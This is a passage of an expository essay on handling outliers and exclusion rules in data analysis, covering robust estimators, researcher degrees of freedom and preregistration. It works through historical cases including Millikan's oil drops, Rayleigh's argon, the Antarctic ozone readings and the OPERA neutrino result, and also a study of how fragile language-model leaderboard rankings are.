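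Hampel's figure of a 10 to 20 percent loss of efficiency, for good rejection rules on high-quality data, therefore mainly reflects the doubtful cases. Rejecting outliers by eye worked about as well as these rules. In *Statisticians Are Fairly Robust Estimators of Location*, Relles and Rogers (1977) asked statisticians to estimate the centre of simulated samples, rejecting any values they thought they should, and compared their answers with those of robust estimators. The statisticians avoided the very large errors of least squares but were less accurate than the best robust estimators. Only five people took part, so the size of their efficiency loss is uncertain. They also had no notebook to consult and did not know how the values arose, and this kind of information is what gives a human analyst an advantage over a formula.

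Reducing an outlier's weight is not always better than deleting it. In a 2001 overview, Hampel puts the avoidable loss of Huber's estimator at 10 to 20 percent in typical cases with outliers, about the same as the loss from rejecting outliers by eye. The loss occurs because distant values still have the maximum influence the estimator allows. The estimators that do better than deletion are mostly those that lower a value's weight gradually to zero as it gets farther from the rest of the data.

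Some statisticians objected to the whole approach. George Box, who had introduced the word "robust" into statistics, held that analysts should adopt a more realistic model instead of tampering with the data. In practice the two approaches can lead to similar calculations. If an analyst assumes that the errors follow Student's distribution with 5 degrees of freedom and looks for the most probable centre, an observation five units out gets one-sixth of the weight of an observation in the middle. An advantage of Box's approach is that the analyst must state an assumption about the errors, which other people can then check.

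### Stigler's test on historical measurements

Simulations can favour robust estimators because whoever designs the simulation chooses how many outliers to include. In *Do Robust Estimators Work with Real Data?* (1977), the statistician Stephen Stigler instead tested eleven estimators on twenty sets of real measurements whose true values had since become known. The data sets covered the sun's parallax, which gives its distance, measured in 1761; the earth's density, measured in 1798; and the speed of light, measured around 1880. He compared each estimator's results with the modern values.

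Light trimming did somewhat better than the mean, but the mean compared well with many of the newer proposals. This was awkward for researchers in the field, who had spent more than a decade showing how bad the mean was.

The result is weaker evidence for the mean than it appears. Measurements made with the same apparatus can all share an error that no choice of weights will remove. Suppose every reading of the speed of light is 100 kilometres per second too high, and the mean has a standard error of 8. Its mean squared error is 100² + 8² = 10,064. An estimator with a 20 percent smaller variance would reduce this only to 10,051. Comparing estimates with the truth is the right way to test a whole experiment, but a poor way to compare estimators when shared errors are large. Stigler did consider bias in the data sets.

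The twenty sets also did not come from twenty separate experiments. Stigler divided Albert Michelson's 1879 measurements into five sets of 20 for convenience. *Michelson, the Master of Light, and his data* notes that several later researchers mistook these for five actual experiments. Michelson's report shows that he made as many as ten measurements on some days and none on others, and that several conditions varied over that time. Treating all the measurements as independent and alike is only a first approximation.

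Stigler's finding is compatible with the theory if his data sets contained few gross errors. With errors like those Jeffreys described, the mean might have an efficiency of 90 percent, which would make its standard error only 5 percent larger than the best possible. Twenty data sets could not reliably show such a small difference. For careful measurements, robust methods are therefore useful mainly as protection in case gross errors occur. The case for using them is much stronger for routine data, in which gross errors are common.

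### How much contamination to allow for

The median and the MAD tolerate almost 50 percent bad data, but Huber warns against demanding as much from every method. He considers uncritical insistence on a breakdown point near 50 percent "just as foolish" as uncritical use of a method whose breakdown point is below 5 percent. Huber thinks that Tukey's emphasis on very long tails and a 1983 paper on breakdown that he wrote with David Donoho led some people to exaggerate the importance of breakdown in fitting lines and curves.

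Suppose an instrument spoils 10 percent of its readings, always making them too high, and an analyst averages 20 readings at a time. Trimming 10 percent removes two values from each end, so three bad readings are enough to spoil the result. Three or more occur in 32 percent of samples, even though the breakdown point equals the average error rate. Trimming 25 percent removes five values from each end, and only about 1 percent of samples contain six or more bad readings. On clean normal data, 25 percent trimming requires about 20 percent more observations than the mean for the same precision, whereas the median requires 57 percent more. In this example, the median's extra protection doesn't justify the additional observations unless the error rate is much higher than 10 percent.

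A high breakdown point also helps only if most of the observations are good, which can be impossible to establish in a very small sample. The Analytical Methods Committee gives the example of three copper measurements, 2.9, 3.1 and 28.95. Huber's estimator gives 3.22 if the analyst takes the spread from the MAD, but 11.65 if they estimate the spread together with the centre. The first answer fits a sample of two reliable values and an outlier, and the second fits a sample of three very variable values, but only other data can show which description is correct.

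Robust methods also cannot make up for bad data. In another of the committee's examples, 31 determinations of nickel in a Canadian rock ranged from 5.2 to 125 parts per million. The mean was 16.0 and the robust estimates were about 11.6, but their standard error was about 1.0 even after downweighting. The committee concluded that the chemists had learned very little from the 31 determinations.

### Outliers that nobody examines

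A serious objection to reducing weights automatically is that nobody has to notice the outlier, whereas deletion requires someone to. The program can produce a sensible-looking average without anyone learning that an instrument has failed or that one patient responded unusually well to a drug.

The people who developed these methods were aware of the danger. Hampel wrote in 1973 that computers were processing more and more data without any competent statistician looking at them. He saw this as a reason to use robust methods, since least squares does worse when nobody checks the data, but he added that the program "should also report the outliers separately". In his view, robust estimators help control and expose contamination, but the analyst must still interpret it.

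Producing such a list takes little extra work, because the program has already calculated the weights. The Analytical Methods Committee recommends checking every value more than two robust standard deviations from the robust estimate against the original records. For the copper data this means every value above 4.53, which includes the 5.28 and would also have included the 4.77 that Grubbs's test accepts. For the sleep data, with the spread taken from the MAD, the limits are 0.20 and 2.57 hours, so the list would contain both the 0.0 and the 4.6. About one value in 20 falls outside such limits in clean normal data, which is far too many to delete but a reasonable number to look up.

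The committee also advises analysts to calculate the ordinary estimates alongside the robust ones and to examine the data carefully when the two differ markedly. Tukey likewise advised people to think hard whenever a robust result disagreed with the classical one, and he thought it mattered little which robust method they used as long as they used one. In the sleep data, the mean is 1.58 hours and Huber's estimate is 1.38, so an analyst following this advice would go back to the ninth patient's records.

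A robust standard deviation describes the spread of the reliable observations. For the copper data it is 0.66 parts per million, whereas the ordinary standard deviation of all 24 values is 5.3. A laboratory that quoted only the 0.66 would mislead its customers about how far a single measurement can be wrong, because a customer who receives one measurement has nothing to compare it with and cannot give it less weight. Deleting outliers understates the spread even more, since the committee's standard deviation was 0.53 after it deleted both high values.

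## Fixing the exclusion rule in advance and testing the result afterwards

Deleting the 4.6 from the sleep data lowers the average gain but raises Student's t from 4.06 to 5.66. The p-value, which is the probability of a t at least this far from zero if the drugs were equally good, falls from 0.003 to 0.0005. An analyst who ran the test both ways and reported only the second version would have the stronger result, and could still present the deletion as cautious because it removed the largest gain.

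### Why t rises without the largest gain

The deletion lowers the mean by 21 percent but the standard error by 43 percent. Wisler and Ghosh (2026), in *Outliers (typically) cannot cause type I errors in one-sample/paired t-tests*, work out when this happens. Suppose an analyst adds one observation to n others. Let m be the mean of the others divided by their standard deviation, and let Δ be the distance of the new observation above their mean, also in standard deviations. Then

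t = √(n + 1) × (m + Δ/(n + 1)) / √((n − 1)/n + Δ²/(n + 1))

For the nine other patients m is 1.89, and the 4.6 lies 5.09 standard deviations above their mean, so Δ is 5.09 and t is 4.06. A small Δ raises the top of the fraction and hardly changes the bottom, so t rises. When Δ is large, the top and bottom grow at the same rate and t falls towards 1, which is no evidence of a difference. t is highest, at 6.40, when the tenth value is 1.56 hours. Any gain above 2.72 hours makes t lower than it is without the tenth patient. If a slipped decimal point had turned the 4.6 into 46, t would be 1.28.

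Wisler and Ghosh also checked 46 sets of paired data from two R packages. In 23 of them, the largest difference in the direction of the effect was more than two standard deviations above the mean of the rest. Including that value lowered t in nine of the 23, including the sleep data. It made an insignificant result significant in only one set, where a less extreme value would have raised t further. So in small paired experiments, deleting an outlier often helps an analyst who wants significance, even when the outlier favours the effect.

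Deleting unfavourable values helps produce a significant result more predictably. *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* (2016) simulated a million samples of each size from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. A test at the 5 percent level gave a false positive in 5 percent of them, as expected. Removing the most negative value from each sample and testing again raised that rate noticeably.

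### Seventy-two ways to clean one experiment

Few researchers would openly delete a value because it spoils the result, but they often have several defensible exclusion rules to choose from, and they can choose, knowingly or not, after seeing which result each rule gives. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, call such decisions about data and analysis *researcher degrees of freedom*.

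Simmons and colleagues use the example of reaction time, the delay before someone presses a button. They checked which responses researchers had excluded in about 30 articles from one psychology journal. Some researchers defined "too fast" as the fastest 2.5 percent, others as more than two standard deviations below the mean, or as under 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. "Too slow" had twelve definitions, from the slowest 10 percent to anything over 5,000 milliseconds. Combining the six lower limits with the twelve upper ones gives 72 rules. Simmons and colleagues saw a problem in the fact that none of these rules is necessarily wrong, because a researcher can justify whichever one gives the desired result.

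"False-Positive Psychology" measured the effect of other choices by simulation, drawing two groups of 20 from the same distribution 15,000 times. The freedom to choose between two related outcome measures and their average raised the false-positive rate from 5 to 9.5 percent. Adding the options to recruit more participants, adjust for gender and drop an experimental condition raised it to 60.7 percent. In an experiment with real students, the same kind of flexibility produced the false finding that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people almost a year and a half younger, with a p-value of 0.040.

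Later simulations tested exclusion itself. *The hazards of dealing with response time outliers* (2023) simulated two conditions that did not differ and added a delay of up to two seconds to one response in ten. Choosing among three ways of handling the outliers doubled the false-positive rate, and choosing among six tripled it. *Big little lies* (2023) tried twelve methods in turn, each with at least three tests, and the rate reached almost 30 percent. Twelve independent tests alone would have given 46 percent, but the rate was lower because analyses that use different exclusion rules share most of their data.

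*Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* (2020) points out that repeated attempts also give a real effect more chances to show up, so how many of the resulting discoveries are false depends on how often the researchers were looking for something real. But the reported p-value is wrong whether or not the effect is real. A developer who tries several pruning thresholds and keeps the one with the best benchmark score has the same freedom to choose among results.

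### Millikan's oil drops

The American physicist Robert Millikan left a record of the data he excluded when he could see the results. He measured the charge of the electron by timing charged oil drops as they fell under gravity and rose in an electric field. Felix Ehrenhaft, in Vienna, was reporting charges smaller than the one Millikan had measured for the electron, so a drop with an unusual charge mattered. In his 1913 paper, Millikan gave results for 58 drops and described them as "all of the drops experimented upon during 60 consecutive days".

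The laboratory notebooks contradict this. The physicist and historian Allan Franklin counted 175 drops in them, 107 of which date from the period that produced the published 58. Next to some results Millikan wrote comments such as "Beauty" and "Error high will not use".

The historian Gerald Holton, who wrote about the notebooks in 1978, thought Millikan's assumptions had guided the selection. Millikan was already convinced that charge comes in whole units. He calculated results as he worked and took a drop that disagreed as a sign of a faulty measurement. Holton did not treat this as fraud. Ehrenhaft had been much less selective with the data and had reached the wrong conclusion.

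Franklin recalculated the unpublished drops in 1981 and found that many of the exclusions had technical reasons, such as too few readings or apparatus that was not yet working properly. Some exclusions looked selective. One drop gave a charge about 40 percent too low, and Franklin suspected that Millikan had left it out to avoid giving Ehrenhaft evidence to use against him. Putting the excluded drops back hardly changes the estimated charge, though it makes the estimate somewhat less precise.

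Millikan's value was about 0.6 percent too low, mainly because he used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. That error affected every drop, so no selection of drops could have removed it. The exclusions did little harm to the result, but his readers could not have known this, because he told them he had excluded no drops.

### Deciding before the result is known

One remedy is *preregistration*, in which researchers deposit a dated plan of the analysis before they see the data. The plan has to be specific, because "We will exclude outliers" leaves all 72 reaction-time rules open. It needs to state the variable, the limit, the observations used to calculate the mean and standard deviation, and whether to repeat the procedure after a deletion. For the sleep data, a plan to apply Grubbs's test once at the 5 percent level would have deleted the 4.6, and a plan to apply it once at 1 percent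 would have kept it. With either plan, readers would know that the choice did not depend on t, but not whether the 4.6 was a mistake.

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) later put particular weight on preregistration. General advice is easier to misapply than a written plan. A 2012 article they quoted, for example, cited their earlier paper as a reason for avoiding "an unnecessarily large sample", although they had asked in that paper for at least 20 observations per condition.

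No plan can foresee every fault. If someone knocks a balance out of adjustment halfway through an experiment, the chemist should not keep the spoiled weighings just because the plan didn't cover the accident. *Blind exclusion* can handle such cases. A colleague hides the information that would show how each exclusion affects the result, such as which patient received which drug, until the analyst has settled them all. For the same purpose, physicists sometimes add a secret number to their measurements and subtract it only when the selection is final. With blind exclusion, Millikan could still have rejected drops for bad timing or unsteady voltage, but not for having the wrong charge.

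### Fixed rules that still mislead

An exclusion rule fixed in advance can still be a bad one. Bakker and Wicherts (2014), in *Outlier removal, sum scores, and the inflation of the type I error*, simulated psychological tests on which each person's score is the number of correct answers. On a short, difficult test most people score low and a few score well, so many of the "outliers" are simply high scores. Deleting everyone more than two standard deviations from the mean and then comparing two groups with a t test produced false positives more than 20 percent of the time, instead of the expected 5 percent. The problem was particularly severe when researchers could change the limit after seeing its effect.

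Part of the problem is that researchers often apply the limit to each group separately. André (2022), in *Outlier Exclusion Procedures Must be Blind to the Researcher's Hypothesis*, found that this practice and exclusion across the pooled data were both common in a leading psychology journal, and argued that excluding outliers separately by group contradicts the logic of the significance test. The test estimates how large a difference chance would produce if both groups came from the same distribution, but separate limits treat the groups as different from the start.

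Suppose the mean reaction times of two groups differ only by chance, at 500 and 560 milliseconds, and each group has a standard deviation of 100. A rule that sets limits two standard deviations from each group's own mean keeps values from 300 to 700 in the first group and from 360 to 760 in the second. It would delete a time of 730 only from the first group and a time of 340 only from the second, and both deletions would widen the gap between the means. Limits calculated from the pooled data run from about 321 to 739 and keep both values.

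André concluded that researchers should exclude outliers without regard to the hypothesis, and in his simulations exclusion across the pooled data never raised the false-positive rate. Karch (2023) objected in *Outliers May Not Be Automatically Removed* that those simulations covered only groups with identical distributions. If the 60-millisecond difference is real, the pooled limits remove mostly fast responses from the faster group and mostly slow responses from the slower one, which pulls the means together.

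Karch repeated André's design with a true difference of 0.8 standard deviations and ran each combination of conditions 100,000 times. For normal data, a sample size of 250 and a pooled limit of two standard deviations, the estimated difference was on average 18 percent too small. The 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true difference only 56 percent of the time. With larger samples they contained it even less often, because the intervals became narrower around the same wrong value.

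False positives also returned when the groups had equal means but unequal spreads. When the data were skewed and one group had four times the variance of the other, applying a limit of three standard deviations to the pooled data produced a false positive in 61 percent of samples. The limit removed more of the long upper tail from the more variable group, which created a difference between the means. With normal data, the false positive rate rose only slightly.

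The two papers are compatible. Excluding outliers within conditions assumes that the groups differ, while excluding them across conditions assumes that they do not, and each method fails when its assumption is wrong. *The Appropriateness of Outlier Exclusion Approaches Depends on the Expected Contamination*, a commentary on André, defends exclusion within conditions when pooled limits would worsen a selection bias. It concludes that the choice must depend on how the bad values arise.

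Karch recommends correcting or deleting values known to be wrong and using robust methods for the rest. One such method is the Yuen-Welch test, which compares trimmed means and uses a standard error that accounts for the trimming. Bakker and Wicherts also recommend it, and found that it kept the false-positive rate near 5 percent with little loss of power. But in skewed data, the difference between trimmed means may not equal the difference between ordinary means, so the test suits only researchers willing to estimate the difference between trimmed means.

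### Reporting more than one analysis

Simmons and colleagues ask authors who eliminate observations to also report the results with those observations included. This takes a sentence or two and shows readers whether the finding depends on the exclusion. Readers still can't tell how many other rules the authors tried, and the practice works only if authors disclose that they excluded something. In *Outlier Removal and the Relation with Reporting Errors and Quality of Psychological Research*, Bakker and Wicherts (2014) examined psychology articles that mentioned no exclusions. In 41 percent of them, the sample size implied by a t test did not match the one in the text, though missing answers could explain some of these mismatches. They also found no sign that articles reporting outlier removal had weaker evidence than the others, but undisclosed exclusions in the comparison group could have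 hidden a difference.

A *multiverse analysis* goes further and runs every reasonable combination of choices. The psychologist Sara Steegen and colleagues introduced the name in 2016. A small one for the sleep data looks like this:

| Treatment | Estimate (hours) | t | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all ten patients | 1.58 | 4.06 | 0.003 |
| Delete the 4.6 | 1.24 | 5.66 | 0.0005 |
| Trim 10 percent from each end, with the matching standard error | 1.40 | 6.05 | 0.0005 |
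| Delete the 0.0 and the 4.6 and treat the other eight as the whole sample | 1.40 | 7.94 | 0.0001 |
| Count only who gained: nine patients, with none losing | – | – | 0.004 |

Every row supports a difference between the drugs, so that conclusion does not depend on the ninth patient, although the size of the difference does to some extent.

The table also shows the method's weak points. The fourth row has the smallest p-value, but its analysis is unreasonable because the standard error ignores the deletion of both extremes. Researchers still have to decide which analyses belong in the multiverse, and they could fill it with variants that favour one answer. The five significant results are not independent confirmations, since they all come from the same ten patients. The rows also estimate different quantities, so their average would have no clear meaning.

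### Counting the observations that matter

Researchers can also test a finished result by finding the fewest observations they would have to drop to reverse it. Trying every subset is impractical. Broderick and colleagues point out that there are more than a billion ways to drop four observations from 400, so trying them all at one second per analysis would take over 33 years. According to *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024), older methods of measuring influence avoid this search by examining only observations that the analyst names in advance.

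Broderick and colleagues replace the search with an approximation:

1. Give each observation a weight of 1. Dropping it means changing the weight to 0.
2. Calculate each observation's *influence score*, the rate at which the result changes as that weight changes, starting from the full data.
3. Sort the scores and add them up, beginning with the observations that do most to support the conclusion, until the total is large enough to reverse it.
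4. Delete those observations and run the analysis again.

For a mean, the influence score is the residual divided by the number of observations. The 4.6 has a score of 0.30 hours, but deleting it lowers the mean by 0.34. For the 4.6 and the 2.4 together, the predicted fall is 0.38 and the actual fall is 0.48. The approximation gets worse as the share of deleted data grows, and two patients out of ten is a large share. In a simulated regression with 5,000 observations, Broderick and colleagues found the approximation very good for shares below 2.5 percent.

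The fourth step guarantees that any reversal the method reports is real, but the method can miss some reversals. In the star cluster CYG OB1, deleting all four giants changed the slope about ten times as much as deleting only the brightest. Scores calculated with all four still in the fit can understate such a joint effect.

In the microcredit study from Mexico, the estimated effect of access to loans was a loss of 4.55 dollars in household business profit every two weeks, with a standard error of 5.88. In the check, one household had an influence score of 4.95, enough to change the sign of the estimate. Without that household, the estimate was a gain of 0.40 dollars, with a standard error of 3.19. Dropping 15 of the roughly 16,500 households produced a statistically significant gain of 7.03 dollars, with a standard error of 2.55.

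The change of sign is less remarkable than the fall in the standard error from 5.88 to 3.19, because the original estimate was already well within one standard error of zero. The fall means that a single household accounted for about 70 percent of the estimate's variance. As in the sleep data, removing an extreme value made the result look much more certain.

A study of public health insurance in Oregon had stronger results, with most p-values well below 0.01. The state had chosen by lottery which low-income adults could apply for its Medicaid programme, and a survey of more than 20,000 people found that the winners reported better health on seven measures. Yet dropping about 0.5 percent of the respondents would reverse the sign of most of the effects, and dropping ten people would make the result on one measure insignificant.

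### Sensitivity without error

As Broderick and colleagues proved, such sensitivity does not imply that those ten people, or the household in Mexico, are errors. Their approximation predicts that dropping a share α of the data can reverse the sign of an estimate when

|t| ≤ √N × S

where N is the number of observations, t is the estimate divided by its standard error, and S depends on α and on the shape of the distribution of influence scores. For normally distributed scores and an α of 1 percent, S is 0.0266. With 10,000 observations, dropping 1 percent can therefore reverse any result with a t below about 2.7. With a million observations, the limit is 26.6.

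A larger sample reduces the standard error, but deliberately removing the most favourable 1 percent of a million observations still removes 10,000 of them, which is very different from random sampling.

Removing outliers first does not necessarily make results less sensitive. In a study of Progresa, a Mexican programme that gave cash to poor families, the researchers trimmed very high consumption figures, which affected only the households that were not poor. Broderick and colleagues found that the results for those households were still much more sensitive than the results for the poor ones.

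The sleep data are the opposite case. No deletion can make the average gain negative, because no patient had a negative difference. Someone would have to drop four of the ten patients to push the p-value above 0.05. The most effective four to drop are those with gains of 2.4, 1.8, 1.4 and 1.3 hours, all unremarkable. The patient with the 4.6-hour gain has to stay in, because that value keeps the standard error large.

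Broderick and colleagues advise researchers to keep sensitive results but be more careful about applying them to other populations. If losing ten respondents changes the conclusion, a slightly different survey in another state might change it too. People who could not be reached or who refused to answer are a related worry, because they are seldom missing at random.

The check still needs a standard for how much influence is too much. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) criticizes using a change of sign as that standard, because it can flag stable effects and miss problematic influence. The paper proposes testing whether the most influential set has more influence than ordinary sampling variation would produce. If it does, that is a better reason to go back to the records than a change of sign alone.

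### Two votes and the top of a ranking

Huang and colleagues applied the approximation to Chatbot Arena and similar platforms, which rank language models with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each language model a score θ and sets the probability that model i beats model j at

1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

The scores are those that make the recorded votes most probable. To test the top of a ranking, Huang and colleagues pair each model in the top group with each model outside it, starting with the pairs whose scores are closest. For each pair, they look for a small set of votes whose removal would swap the two models, drop those votes and recalculate the whole ranking. The votes can involve any models, not only that pair. The test takes less than three minutes on a laptop processor for a data set of about 50,000 votes.

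The table shows how many votes or games they had to drop to change first place. It includes two sports for comparison.

| Data | Judges | Dropped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language models | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
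| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language models | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| ATP tennis | – | 6 of 278 | 2.16% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

MT-bench was the only language-model benchmark whose rankings could not be overturned by removing 1 percent of its votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that the reason is its 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, whereas the other platforms rely on whatever their users ask and prefer. MT-bench also compares only six models. Rankings are harder to overturn when the scores are further apart, so we can't tell from the table whether its rankings held because of the quality of the votes or the size of the gaps between scores.

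The two leaders on Chatbot Arena were both preview versions of GPT-4, and they were probably almost tied, since deleting two votes was enough to change their order. The platform also publishes a ranking based on confidence intervals, which should show ties. But on some of the platforms, even a model that these intervals put alone in first place lost that position after a few votes were deleted.

Huang and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5.1, to evaluate the two decisive votes, and it rated both as unlike what a typical user would prefer. That is a reason to examine the votes, but deleting them because they decide first place would mean choosing an exclusion for its effect on the result. Anyone who wanted the other model to win could use the same list to choose which votes to delete. Huang and colleagues instead recommend running the check before publishing a ranking, and collecting better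 votes. Platforms could ask users how confident they are, filter out prompts that do not distinguish between models, and send specialized questions to people who know the subject.

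## Following up the observations that were set aside

An analyst who excludes a value openly, under a rule fixed in advance, keeps bias out of the result but still doesn't know why the value diverged. In 1874 William Stanley Jevons advised against excluding a reading merely because it diverged from the rest. Harter quotes him as saying that anyone who neglects such a reading may be neglecting "the possible clue to a great discovery". Jevons wanted to give the reading some weight in the mean provisionally and do further research to find out whether it was right.

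### Records, clusters and repeated measurements

An excluded reading can be followed up only if it still exists. The safest practice is to leave the original file untouched and mark exclusions in a separate column, along with the time, place, instrument, observer and reason. Historians could recalculate the results for Millikan's unpublished oil drops only because his notebooks still contained the measurements.

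With such a record, the analyst can sort the excluded readings by time, place and instrument. Independent blunders should be scattered. Suppose a laboratory uses four balances equally often and excludes 20 weighings in a year. About five should come from each balance. If 12 come from the same one, that is unusual enough to justify inspecting that balance, because the probability that any of the four would reach 12 by chance is about 1 in 270.

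A cluster of outliers suggests a common cause, but not necessarily a fault. The four outlying stars in CYG OB1 lay close together because they were all giants. To check for a fault, the chemist can weigh the same samples on another balance. If the deviation remains, it comes from the samples, and if it disappears, the first balance is probably at fault.

Repeating a measurement on the same equipment will expose a recording mistake but not a constant error. Jevons therefore recommended changing the apparatus or the whole method, since the same error is unlikely to affect two different methods. Different methods can still agree on a wrong value, however. If three methods have errors of equal size, each as likely to be too high as too low, the chance that all three err in the same direction is 1 in 4, falling to 1 in 8 with four methods.

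### Rayleigh's two kinds of nitrogen

The British physicist Lord Rayleigh and the chemist William Ramsay discovered argon by following up a difference of one part in a thousand. Rayleigh was weighing nitrogen to determine its density. He bubbled air through ammonia and passed it through a red-hot tube, where the oxygen in the air combined with hydrogen from the ammonia, leaving nitrogen. The results agreed well, and he thought the work was complete. But, as he recounts in his lecture *Argon* (1895), he thought it best to use more than one method, so he also tried the usual one, which removes the oxygen with red-hot copper. This gas was heavier by one part in a thousand, and repeating the measurements made the difference clearer.

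In 1892 Rayleigh published the puzzle in a letter to *Nature*, *Density of Nitrogen*, and asked chemists for suggestions. He had already tested for the obvious impurities. Leftover oxygen could have made the heavier gas too heavy, but that would have required about 1 percent, and a chemical test found none. Hydrogen could have made the lighter gas too light, so Rayleigh added one or two parts per thousand of hydrogen to the heavier gas before it entered the furnace. The density did not change, which showed that the apparatus was removing the hydrogen.

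Rayleigh then tried to make the discrepancy larger, which he thought was better than trying to get rid of it. In the ammonia method, about one-seventh of the nitrogen comes from the ammonia and the rest from the air. He replaced the air with pure oxygen, so that all the nitrogen came from ammonia, and the difference grew about fivefold, to half a percent. He also prepared nitrogen from other compounds and removed the oxygen from air in other ways. The table gives the weight of each gas in the same globe under standard conditions.

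| Origin of the nitrogen | Preparation | Weight (grams) |
|---|---|---|
| Air | Hot copper | 2.3103 |
| Air | Hot iron | 2.3100 |
| Air | Ferrous hydrate | 2.3102 |
| Compounds | Nitric oxide | 2.3001 |
| Compounds | Nitrous oxide | 2.2990 |
| Compounds | Ammonium nitrite, purified at red heat | 2.2987 |
| Compounds | Urea | 2.2985 |
| Compounds | Ammonium nitrite, purified cold | 2.2987 |

Grubbs's test at the 5 percent level would reject none of the eight weights. They have a mean of 2.3032 grams and a standard deviation of 0.0058 grams, and the most distant weight is only 1.23 standard deviations from the mean, below the limit of 2.13 for eight values. The test would narrowly reject the nitric oxide sample if applied to the five compounds alone, but dropping that sample would only widen the gap between the two groups from 11.2 to 11.4 milligrams.

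Sorting the weights by the origin of the gas makes the difference obvious. The group means are 11 milligrams apart, while the weights within a group differ by at most 1.6 milligrams. Le Moyne College's *Rayleigh nitrogen statistics* calculates a t of 37.3 for the difference, where about 4 would have been convincing. Rayleigh's reason for the grouping was also independent of the weights, since it came from how he had made the gas.

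He could not tell from the test which gas was abnormal. At first he suspected the lighter one, thinking that some of its molecules might have split into atoms. If so, the atoms should have recombined over time, but a sample he kept for eight months did not change in density. The remaining explanation was that the air contained a heavier ingredient.

A colleague referred him to the work of Henry Cavendish, who had asked a century earlier whether the nitrogen in air was all of one kind. Cavendish had used electric sparks to combine the nitrogen with oxygen and had then absorbed the product. About 1/120 of the nitrogen remained. Cavendish recorded this figure and concluded that any second ingredient could make up no more than that.

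Rayleigh repeated the experiment with stronger sparks, and Ramsay removed the nitrogen with red-hot magnesium. Both methods left a gas with the same spectrum, which made up about 1 percent of atmospheric nitrogen. Ramsay found it to be about 20 times as dense as hydrogen, compared with 14 times for nitrogen. At 1 percent, the gas makes atmospheric nitrogen about 0.4 percent heavier, which accounts for most of the discrepancy. Nitrogen made from compounds left only a small fraction of that amount, and Rayleigh attributed this residue to argon dissolved in the water used to handle the nitrogen.

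In 1892 Rayleigh could tell that the difference was real because it was far larger than the scatter between repeated weighings. He had no way yet to know that it came from a new element, and his first explanation was wrong. He needed further experiments that would give different results under each explanation.

### Low ozone readings over Antarctica

According to a popular story, NASA would have discovered the Antarctic ozone hole first if its software had not thrown out the low readings as errors. Some versions blame robust statistics. OzDASL's *Finding the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, a page in an online library of teaching examples, notes that people often use the story as a warning about how to treat outliers.

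The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim could not remember where he had first heard the story about the ozone hole. Some of the colleagues he asked knew it too, but none could supply any facts. After someone showed him a version in a German newspaper, he asked NASA. He printed the reply from Richard McPeters, the head of the agency's ozone processing team, in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990).

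McPeters wrote that the software never threw data away. The satellite instrument made about 50 million measurements a year, and the software flagged any that looked doubtful, including ozone readings below 180 Dobson units. Nobody had reported a reliable measurement that low before 1983.

In July 1984 the team processed the data for October 1983 and noticed a sudden increase in these flags. The instrument might have been faulty, so they compared its readings with the only ground measurements they had, from the American station at the South Pole. The station had reported 300 units where the satellite showed less than 180.

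The station's readings were wrong because its observers had measured at the wrong wavelengths. A 1986 paper described its data for October to December 1983 as "erroneous and uncorrectable". The NASA team had found nothing wrong with the satellite data. According to McPeters, in late 1984 they submitted an abstract reporting the low values, for a conference in Prague the following August. But in May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin published their measurements from the British station at Halley Bay, and received the credit for the discovery.

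McPeters was defending his own team several years after the events, and his word is the only evidence for the submission date. However, the 1986 paper confirms the error at the South Pole, and the conference volume contains the abstract, which covers October 1983 and October 1984. He said the story began when a colleague who was not working on ozone processing at the time gave a wrong answer in a television interview. The evidence therefore points to a delay caused by a bad check, not to deletion.

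The limit of 180 units could detect low ozone only after the level had fallen below 180, a weakness missing from the popular story. A decline from 300 to 190 over several years would not have triggered it. The satellite had been measuring since October 1978, so comparing each October with earlier ones at the same latitudes might have revealed the decline sooner.

In July 1984, the team had reason to doubt that the signal was real. The sudden increase in flags pointed to a common cause, but that could have been an instrument fault, especially since random noise has a larger effect when the sun is low, as it is near the pole. The ground station's figure of 300 then supported this wrong explanation, and it was convincing because it matched past experience. A third set of measurements, from Halley Bay, could have settled the disagreement, but Halley Bay did not send its data to the archive that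 NASA used.

### Neutrinos that arrived too early

In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos, particles with almost no mass, seemed to travel faster than light. The neutrinos travelled through 730 kilometres of rock from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, to a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, found that they arrived 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would have. The statistical uncertainty was 6.9 nanoseconds and the estimated uncertainty from the equipment was 7.4, for a combined uncertainty of about 10, so the result was six standard errors from zero.

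No rule for rejecting outliers could have helped, because the 16,111 detections were consistent with one another. Their average was anomalous because it conflicted with the rest of physics. In 1987, neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light-years away arrived at almost the same time as its light. If they had exceeded the speed of light by the same proportion as OPERA's, about 1 part in 40,000, they would have arrived four years before the light. This was strong evidence against OPERA's result, but it was not conclusive because the star's neutrinos had much less energy than OPERA's.

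The team repeated the measurement with a different beam. CERN normally sent pulses lasting 10.5 microseconds, so the physicists had to infer the travel time by comparing the shape of the pulses with the distribution of arrivals. In October and November 2011, CERN sent bunches lasting 3 nanoseconds, which let the team match each neutrino to its bunch. According to Live Science's *Loose Cable Explains Faulty 'Faster-than-light' Neutrino Result*, the neutrinos again arrived about 60 nanoseconds early. That made an error in the statistical method unlikely. But the repeat used the same clock, and *Some Considerations on Neutrinos and on the Measurement of their Velocity* (2013) reports that the cable leading to it was badly connected during both measurements.

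The cable was part of an 8.3-kilometre optical link that carried a time signal from a GPS receiver on the surface to the clock underground. The team measured the signal's delay in 2006 and 2007, and again in December 2011.

| Measurement | Delay (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|
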